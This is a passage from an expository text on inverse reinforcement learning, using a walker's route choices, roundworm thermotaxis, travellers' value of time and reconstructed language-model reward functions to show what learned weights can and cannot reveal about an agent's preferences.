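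The paper also states that the aim is to learn the right cost function for a specific planner, which makes the learned costs harder to interpret. For example, a planner may allow for a robot's width by assigning each cell the highest cost found in it or next to it. Suppose the walker's shortcut consists of two road cells, one grass cell and two more road cells. This planner assigns the grass cost $g$ to three cells and the road cost $r$ to the other two, so the shortcut costs $2r+3g$. Route A then costs no more than the shortcut if grass costs at least twice as much as road. Without the width rule, the walker's choice of Route A would imply a ratio of at least 4, so the rule halves the lower bound on her dislike of grass even though her behaviour is the same.

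Imprecise demonstrations move the recovered costs even further from the expert's own. People who draw paths by hand sometimes pass too close to an obstacle, which wrongly suggests that the obstacle has a low cost. LEARCH can allow for this by requiring only that the lowest-cost path within a corridor around the drawn path has a lower cost than all other paths. The learner then fits a corrected version of the drawn path. This makes the problem non-convex, so different runs might reach different solutions, but Ratliff and colleagues found all of these satisfactory when they used more than a few examples. They suggest choosing the corridor's width by performance on a validation set.

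The same methods work even where there is no cost function to recover. The project summary by Ratliff and colleagues lists optical character recognition as an application of LEARCH. Someone writing a word is presumably not minimising a cost over letters, but a learned cost can still help a program read the word. Learned costs can therefore predict well without describing anything in the expert's mind.

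When the true cost is unknown, engineers use many maps, training on some and scoring the planner on the rest. Each held-out path tests the learned costs on a choice that wasn't used to fit them. On the walker's maps, the shortcut would immediately show that MMP's first answer of $(2,5)$ is wrong. If a cost function gave the expert's route on 300 out of 300 randomly chosen maps, we could be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of maps of the same kind. Real demonstrators are less exact, so engineers measure average loss instead of counting perfect matches, but the reasoning is the same.

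This assurance covers only maps like those in the sample. After three demonstrations, MMP recovered costs of $(3.5,\,15)$ for the walker, a grass-to-road ratio of 4.29. These costs would pass every test in which crossing the grass saves fewer than four or more than five road cells per grass cell. But on a map where two grass cells save nine road cells, the robot would cross the grass while the walker would go around.

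## What learned weights say about what an agent values

An engineer who needs good routes can test learned costs on new maps and ignore the weights. Researchers who study animals, travellers or language models often want the weights themselves, to learn what the agent values. With a living agent, they have no true cost function to compare their answer with, so it depends on the assumptions they used to choose one cost function from all those that explain the behaviour.

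### Worms on a temperature gradient

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name the study of animal behaviour as one scientific use of IRL and cite *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018), a study of the roundworm *C. elegans*. For this study, the team grew worms at 20 °C, some with food and some without. They then put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked individual worms for an hour. The plate's temperature ran from 14 to 20 °C, from 17 to 23 °C or from 20 to 26 °C. Fed worms gathered near 20 °C in all three ranges, while starved worms left that region.

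A worm can't see where on the plate it is, so the model describes its state $s$ by the temperature and how fast the temperature is changing. The model also needs a guess about what a worm does when it isn't trying to get anywhere. Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that it keeps going in roughly the same direction with random disturbances, which gives a probability $p(s'\mid s)$ for each next state. The worm can change these probabilities, but it pays a control cost that grows with the size of the change. Its best policy is then

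$$\pi(s'\mid s)=\frac{p(s'\mid s)\,e^{v(s')}}{\sum_y p(y\mid s)\,e^{v(y)}},$$

where $v(s)$ is the reward the worm can expect from state $s$ onwards, minus control costs. The researchers chose the $v$ that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring states. They could then calculate the reward of each state from $v$ and $p$.

For fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20 °C. It was higher for warming below 20 °C and for cooling above it, so these worms were using the change in temperature to steer. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20 °C than at the temperatures around it, and it did not depend on the rate of change. The rate of change also made no difference for worms without the temperature-sensing AFD neurons, and these worms moved towards the cold.

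The study found that a model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted the fed worms' next states better than one with temperature alone. The two main patterns in the fed worms' values were too strong to be chance when compared with 1,000 artificial data sets made by shuffling the temperature records. The study also compared the fitted strategy with other ways of steering, such as switching abruptly between seeking warmth and seeking cold. These checks are good evidence about how worms steer, but none compares two rewards that produce the same steering.

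Yamaguchi and colleagues go further and say that they identified which states are pleasant and unpleasant for the worm. This depends on their guess about undirected movement. For any positive function $h$,

$$p(s'\mid s)\,e^{v(s')}=\big[p(s'\mid s)\,h(s')\big]\,e^{v(s')-\ln h(s')}.$$

A worm would therefore move in exactly the same way if its body drifted more readily towards states with a high $h$ and its values there were lower by $\ln h$. If $h=e^v$, the new values are zero everywhere, so the worm has no preferences and its body carries it to 20 °C. The model rules this out by fixing $p$ in advance, after which the movements determine $v$ up to a constant. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics did not require its choice of a normal distribution for $p$.

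### Travellers and the price of a minute

Transport researchers have inferred preferences from routes for decades, and planners use their estimates to judge tolls and new roads. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review this work alongside IRL. In the basic model, traveller $n$ assigns route $i$ the utility

$$U_{in}=\beta\cdot x_{in}+\varepsilon_{in},$$

where $x_{in}$ lists features such as travel time, price and number of turns, $\beta$ holds the weights, and $\varepsilon_{in}$ is random. With the usual distribution for $\varepsilon$, the probability of each route has the same exponential form as in maximum entropy IRL.

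Analysts typically use recorded trips to estimate the value of time, which is the weight on minutes divided by the weight on money. If each minute lowers utility by 0.1 and each pound lowers it by 0.5, a traveller would pay 20 pence to save a minute, or £12 an hour. Analysts have to fix the amount of noise by convention, but that choice doesn't affect the value of time because it scales both weights equally.

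Estimating the ratio still requires other assumptions. Tran and colleagues list a correct utility function, a correct set of alternatives and a way to handle features related to something the analyst left out. The set of alternatives is hard to get right because nobody records which routes a traveller considered. Suppose a walker whose grass-to-road ratio is 3 takes route A because she has never noticed the shortcut with four road cells and one grass cell. An observer who assumes she knew about it will conclude that her ratio is at least 4, so even a carefully reported range will exclude the true value.

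Recursive models treat a trip as a series of choices at junctions, so they don't need to list whole routes. They use the same equations as the soft-optimal expert described earlier, and they require the state to contain everything that affects the traveller's later choices. A driver who turns left out of habit breaks this requirement. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of such habits, along with recording errors, congestion and routes that were closed at the time. If a locked gate kept our walker off the lawn, we would infer a dislike of grass from a model that left out the gate.

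According to the review, accurate predictions of held-out trips show that a model works for the same people on the same network. Testing whether it has recovered their preferences requires an intervention, such as a new toll, or data with known true parameters. Tran and colleagues find that transport evidence from actual interventions is still limited.

### The reward behind a language model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to write text that scores well on a reward meant to stand in for human judgement. Outsiders usually can't inspect that reward. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct one from a model's output. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward.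 Because they knew the true reward, they could test the method for use on models whose reward is unknown.

The researchers treated non-toxic text from the trained model as the expert's choice $o^+$ and toxic text from the original model as the rejected alternative $o^-$. They learned a reward $\hat R(o)=w\cdot h(o)+b$, where $h(o)$ is the model's internal representation of the text. They adapted their loss from maximum-margin methods. It falls as $\hat R(o^+)-\hat R(o^-)$ grows, and its slope is twice as steep when the ordering is wrong. The recovered rewards classified 84 per cent of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. Retraining the smaller model from its starting point with the recovered reward reduced the probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent. Training with the original reward reduced it to 6.7 per cent.

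The same study shows non-uniqueness directly. Sixty rounds of training produced 60 rewards, eight of which classified text about equally well but scored it quite differently. Some gave toxic text large negative scores, and others gave clean text large positive ones. Joselowitz and colleagues count this as a strength because the rewards might reflect a range of human preferences that practitioners can choose from. But the model was trained with a single classifier, and all eight rewards came from the same fitting procedure, so the differences between them aren't evidence of differences between people.

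Some of these differences don't affect the model's choices. The constant $b$ cancels in $\hat R(o^+)-\hat R(o^-)$, so the comparisons can't determine it. A reward that scores clean text 9 and toxic text −1 implies the same choices as one that scores them 1 and −9. The recovered reward for the larger model averaged 7.1 on clean text and −18.6 on toxic text, while the reward for the smaller model averaged 11.1 and 1.1. (One sentence in the paper lists the groups in the opposite order, but the paper's discussion fits only the order given here.) The paper treats the positive score for toxic text as a defect of the smaller model, but that sign depends on $b$. The meaningful measure is the gap between the groups relative to the spread within them, which was about 1.9 standard deviations for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger.

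In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) respond to non-uniqueness by estimating a probability distribution over the weights. They split the comparisons into five rounds, starting each round from the previous round's distribution. For a model with a billion parameters, the distribution narrowed in every round. They then trained the original model on the average reward from each round. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive fragments that lost the topic. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. A reward can thus rank ordinary text reasonably well and still fail when a model optimises it, because optimisation leads to text unlike any in the comparisons.

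### What a claim about a weight requires

These studies make several kinds of claim, and some need much more evidence than others. The table shows what the four-route map supports for our walker, who takes route A.

| Claim | What it requires | What the walker's choice supports |
|---|---|---|
| Level: "a grass cell costs her 5" | A unit from outside, such as money or a known amount of noise | Nothing |
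| Sign: "grass is a cost to her" | A meaningful zero and a complete list of features | Yes, if only road and grass matter |
| Rank: "grass is worse than road" | Comparable units | Yes, cell for cell |
| Ratio: "grass is 2.5 times as bad" | Limits from both sides, from trades she refused and trades she accepted | Only that the ratio is at least 2 |
| Prediction: "she will avoid the lawn" | Agreement among all consistent weights | Yes, if each grass cell saves fewer than two road cells |

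Whether the sign of a weight is meaningful depends on the problem. On a walk that ends, adding a constant to every step can change the best route, so it matters whether a value is above or below zero. It doesn't matter when a language model chooses between two complete texts, as the constant $b$ showed. Leaving out a feature can also reverse a sign. If all the grass is shaded, someone who loves grass but hates shade, with weights of $(1,-45,50)$, also takes route A.

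The learned weights make grass 2.5 times as bad as road, but only part of that figure reflects the walker's preferences. Her refusal of route B shows that she finds grass at least twice as bad, and the remaining 0.5 comes from MMP's loss and norm. Anyone who publishes the figure without naming the loss and norm is presenting their own modelling choices as her preferences.

A prediction can be reliable even when the underlying weight is unknown. For example, a prediction of the worms' behaviour in a fourth temperature gradient could be right under many ways of dividing their behaviour between drift and desire, as long as the drift stays the same.

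### Units and overlapping features

A weight's size depends on the units of its feature, so the largest weight doesn't always belong to the most important feature, though readers often assume it does. If each cell is 10 metres long and we record road in cells but grass in metres, the walker's true weights of $(1,5)$ for road and grass become $(1,\,0.5)$, and road seems to matter twice as much as grass.

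Analysts often deal with this by standardising the features, which means dividing each by its standard deviation. The weights then measure the effect of a typical difference in each feature, but what counts as typical depends on the map. Across the four routes, the standard deviation is 3.84 for road cells and 2.05 for grass cells, so grass appears 2.7 times as important as road. If the park closes route C, which the walker would almost never take, the standard deviations fall to 2.49 and 0.94, and grass appears only 1.9 times as important, even though her tastes haven't changed. A standardised weight can be a useful summary of what drives choices on one map, but it isn't a fixed property of the person.

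Overlapping features cause a different problem. If the engineer adds shade to the list of features and every grass cell is shaded, MMP's margins require the grass and shade weights to add up to at least 5, and the shortest vector that meets them is $(2,\,2.5,\,2.5)$. The grass weight is now only 1.25 times the road weight, although the walker and her route have not changed. With a third copy of the same feature, such as "soft ground", each copy gets 1.67 and grass appears to matter less than road.

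This splitting is hard to notice when there are hundreds of features with no names, as in a language model's internal representation. Error bars may not reveal it either. Bou and colleagues approximate their distribution by treating the weights as independent, which is a common way to save computation. Suppose the data fix the sum of the grass and shade weights to within 0.1 but leave their difference uncertain by 10. Each weight alone is uncertain by about 5. But the best approximation with independent weights, by Bou and colleagues' criterion, gives each an uncertainty of only 0.1, because it can't represent that one weight can rise if the other falls. A narrow distribution of this kind can therefore come from the approximation as well as the evidence.

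### When the model of the expert is wrong

We have assumed so far that the walker minimises her costs, perhaps with some noise. If that assumption is wrong, even complete data can lead to the wrong weights. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, an agent's behaviour depends on both a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour.

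Here are three explanations of why the walker takes route A:

- She has costs of $(1,5)$ and picks the route with the lowest total.
- She has costs of $(-1,-5)$ and picks the route with the highest total, which is A at −8.
- She has costs of $(0,0)$ and follows a fixed habit of taking the routes she takes.

The second walker enjoys grass but reliably acts against her own interests. She will make the same choices as the first on every map, so the new maps that shrink the cone can't distinguish the two walkers. The third case is the worm, which wants nothing.

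Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to find the right one, because the bad explanations are about as simple as the good one. Changing the sign of both the costs and the planner adds hardly anything to the description, and the habit explanation needs no costs at all. In Skalse and Abate's summary, an observer who learns the planner and the reward together from one source of data, and prefers simple pairs, will always face degenerate solutions.

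Most methods avoid this by assuming a planner. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which mistakes in that assumption are harmless. They consider an observer with unlimited data who assumes one model of the expert while the expert follows another. The observer meets their weaker standard if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger standard if the learned reward also ranks all other policies in the same order.

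Their results cover three models of the expert: optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

| Model the observer assumes | Mistakes that still give the right optimal policies | Mistakes that still give the right order of policies |
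|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the order can be wrong even without a mistake |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong noise level, and others with no simple description | A wrong noise level only |

The result in the Boltzmann row is more useful for building a robot that picks the right route than for understanding what a person values. Suppose the walker takes A on 90 per cent of her walks, and otherwise picks one of the other three routes at random. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise will correctly conclude that A is best for her. But because she takes B and D equally often, he will also conclude that they are equally bad, and solving for the weights gives a ratio of exactly 3. He would get 3 whether her true ratio was 2.5 or 50. In this case he could tell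 from the data that something was wrong, because his weights imply that she takes route C about once in 110,000 walks, when in fact she takes it once in 30.

Every row of the table assumes that the observer has the right discount factor and knows where actions lead. Suppose a walker passes a kiosk worth 10 to her on the way to a café worth 11, which is one minute further on, and she has time for only one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the café is worth 9.9 to her when she reaches the kiosk, so she stops there. An observer who assumes she is perfectly patient wrongly concludes that she likes the kiosk more than the café.

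Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a discount factor close to the true one doesn't guarantee a reward with similar optimal policies. In 2023 they had expected that it would give one, but left the question open. They measured the difference between rewards with a distance called STARC, which is 0 when two rewards put all policies in the same order and 1 when the orders are opposite. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for a small mistake about where actions lead. Part of the reason is that small differences in discounting build up over time. A reward 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.37 with a discount factor of 0.99 and by 0.13 with 0.98.

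Another theorem in the same paper concerns small errors in the observed policy, which any finite record contains. Under every continuous model, including the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal ones, such an error can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1. This is the worst case over all possible rewards, and the effect is usually smaller. The worst cases include experts with very weak preferences. With noise 1, walkers with weights of $(0.001,\,0.005)$ and $(-0.001,\,-0.005)$ each take every route on about 25 per cent of their walks, and their shares for any route differ by at most about half a percentage point. An observer could easily confuse them, although they rank the routes in opposite orders. The same small error would matter much less for a walker with weights of $(1,5)$.

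### Whether assumptions and further data can narrow the choice

People infer one another's preferences every day by assuming a great deal. An observer may reasonably assume that the walker isn't working against herself, which rules out the second explanation above. He could also ask her, or he might know that she washes mud off her shoes. The impossibility result shows that some of the knowledge needed to infer preferences has to come from outside the record of choices, not that preferences are unknowable. An interpretive study should therefore list the assumptions and outside information it used.

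Better models of people seem to help. Skalse and Abate report in their long paper that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested IRL with many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Other researchers have modelled risk aversion, or discounting that falls steeply at first and then levels off. Learning the planner from data has proved harder. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the reward in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

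Restricting the possible rewards can also rule out bad answers. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper describes an extreme case where only one transition has any reward. A wrong discount factor then does no harm, but only because the discount no longer affects which policy is best. As with a short list of features, the expert's actual reward must also fit the restriction.

A comparison between two groups can sometimes replace an assumption. If fed and starved worms drift in the same way when they aren't trying to get anywhere, dividing one policy by the other cancels $p$:

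$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{fed}}(s'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{starved}}(s'\mid s)}=v_{\text{fed}}(s')-v_{\text{starved}}(s')+k(s).$$

Because $k(s)$ here doesn't depend on the next state, the claim that feeding raises the value of 20 °C relative to other temperatures holds despite any error in $p$ that affects both groups equally. This claim is weaker than one about what either group finds pleasant, but the data support it much better. It fails if hunger itself changes how a worm's body moves.

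Some methods narrow the set of permitted weights without adding evidence. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the rewards of language models by focusing more on comparisons that the learned reward gets wrong or scores as nearly tied. One version requires a larger margin on these comparisons. The paper proves that this shrinks the set and concludes that the reward becomes less ambiguous. Raising B's required margin on the four-route map also shrinks the set, but it removes only small weight vectors. As with MMP's original margins, every ratio above 2 is still possible if the weights are large enough.

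### Checking an interpretation

The simplest safeguard is to report the smallest and largest ratio that fit the data. With linear costs this takes two small linear programs, which fix the road weight at 1 and find the minimum and maximum grass weight that satisfy the inequalities from the expert's choices. For the walker's single route the limits are 2 and infinity, and for the three maps considered earlier they are 4 and 6. With real data, the inequalities usually contradict one another, so the analyst has to decide how much error to allow. If we allow the walker's route to cost up to 10 per cent more than the best one, the lower limit falls from 2 to 1.64. The range also depends on the assumed lists of features and available routes. If either list is wrong, the range can exclude the true ratio, as it did for the walker who had never noticed the shortcut.

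An analyst can also refit the data under another loss or norm. If a weight changes a lot, the data didn't determine it. On the four-route map, changing the loss raised the ratio from 2.5 to 4.24. Agreement between fits is less informative. With the cell-count loss, MMP returns $(2,5)$ whether we minimise the length of the weight vector, the sum of the weights or the larger weight. All three fits give a ratio of 2.5, but the true ratio is 5.

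A measure of how much two fitted rewards differ has to ignore changes that don't affect how they rank policies. For each reward, STARC considers all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. It picks the one with the smallest norm, then divides it by that norm to remove the scale. The distance between the two original rewards is half the length of the difference between these rescaled rewards. EPIC, an earlier measure that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, also ignores shaping and scale, but Skalse and Abate prefer STARC for their analysis.

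If the walker makes a single choice among the four routes, the first two steps amount to subtracting the average cost from each route's cost. MMP's weights of $(2,5)$ then lie 0.22 from the true $(1,5)$, while $(1,100)$ lies only 0.07 away. The second estimate exaggerates her dislike of grass twentyfold but ranks the routes correctly as A, D, B, C, whereas MMP's weights put B ahead of D. A small STARC distance therefore means that two rewards would lead to much the same choices in that environment, but their weights and the ratios between them may still be far apart.

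Patel and colleagues used a version of STARC to score rewards recovered from a 410-million-parameter language model whose true reward they knew. These are their results for three maximum entropy methods. AUC measures how well a reward separates the preferred texts from the others, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 score | AUC | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
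| Extra attention to errors found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra attention to near-ties and errors found without labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The reward that predicts preferences most accurately is the furthest from the true reward, so someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the least faithful one. The paper's text claims the lowest distance for the method without labels, but its table contradicts this. In practice, an auditor can't calculate the distances in the last column, because that requires the true reward. For a worm or a closed language model, STARC can only measure how far the candidate rewards are from one another.

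The strongest check is to observe the agent in a situation where the candidates predict different behaviour. The shortcut separates walkers with ratios below 4 from those above. For travellers, a new toll could separate two values of time that fit the present traffic equally well. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested predictions by dividing their recordings into nine equal parts and holding out one at a time. A harder test would be to fit the values on two of the temperature gradients and predict the worms' movements on the third. Retraining a language model on a recovered reward is also a test of this kind, and it exposed the fault in the first-round reward in *The Alignment Auditor*.

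Such tests take effort to design, and sometimes researchers can't run them because, for example, they can't charge a toll on a public road. A correct prediction also doesn't rule out any other candidate that made the same prediction, including the one in which the walker works against herself.
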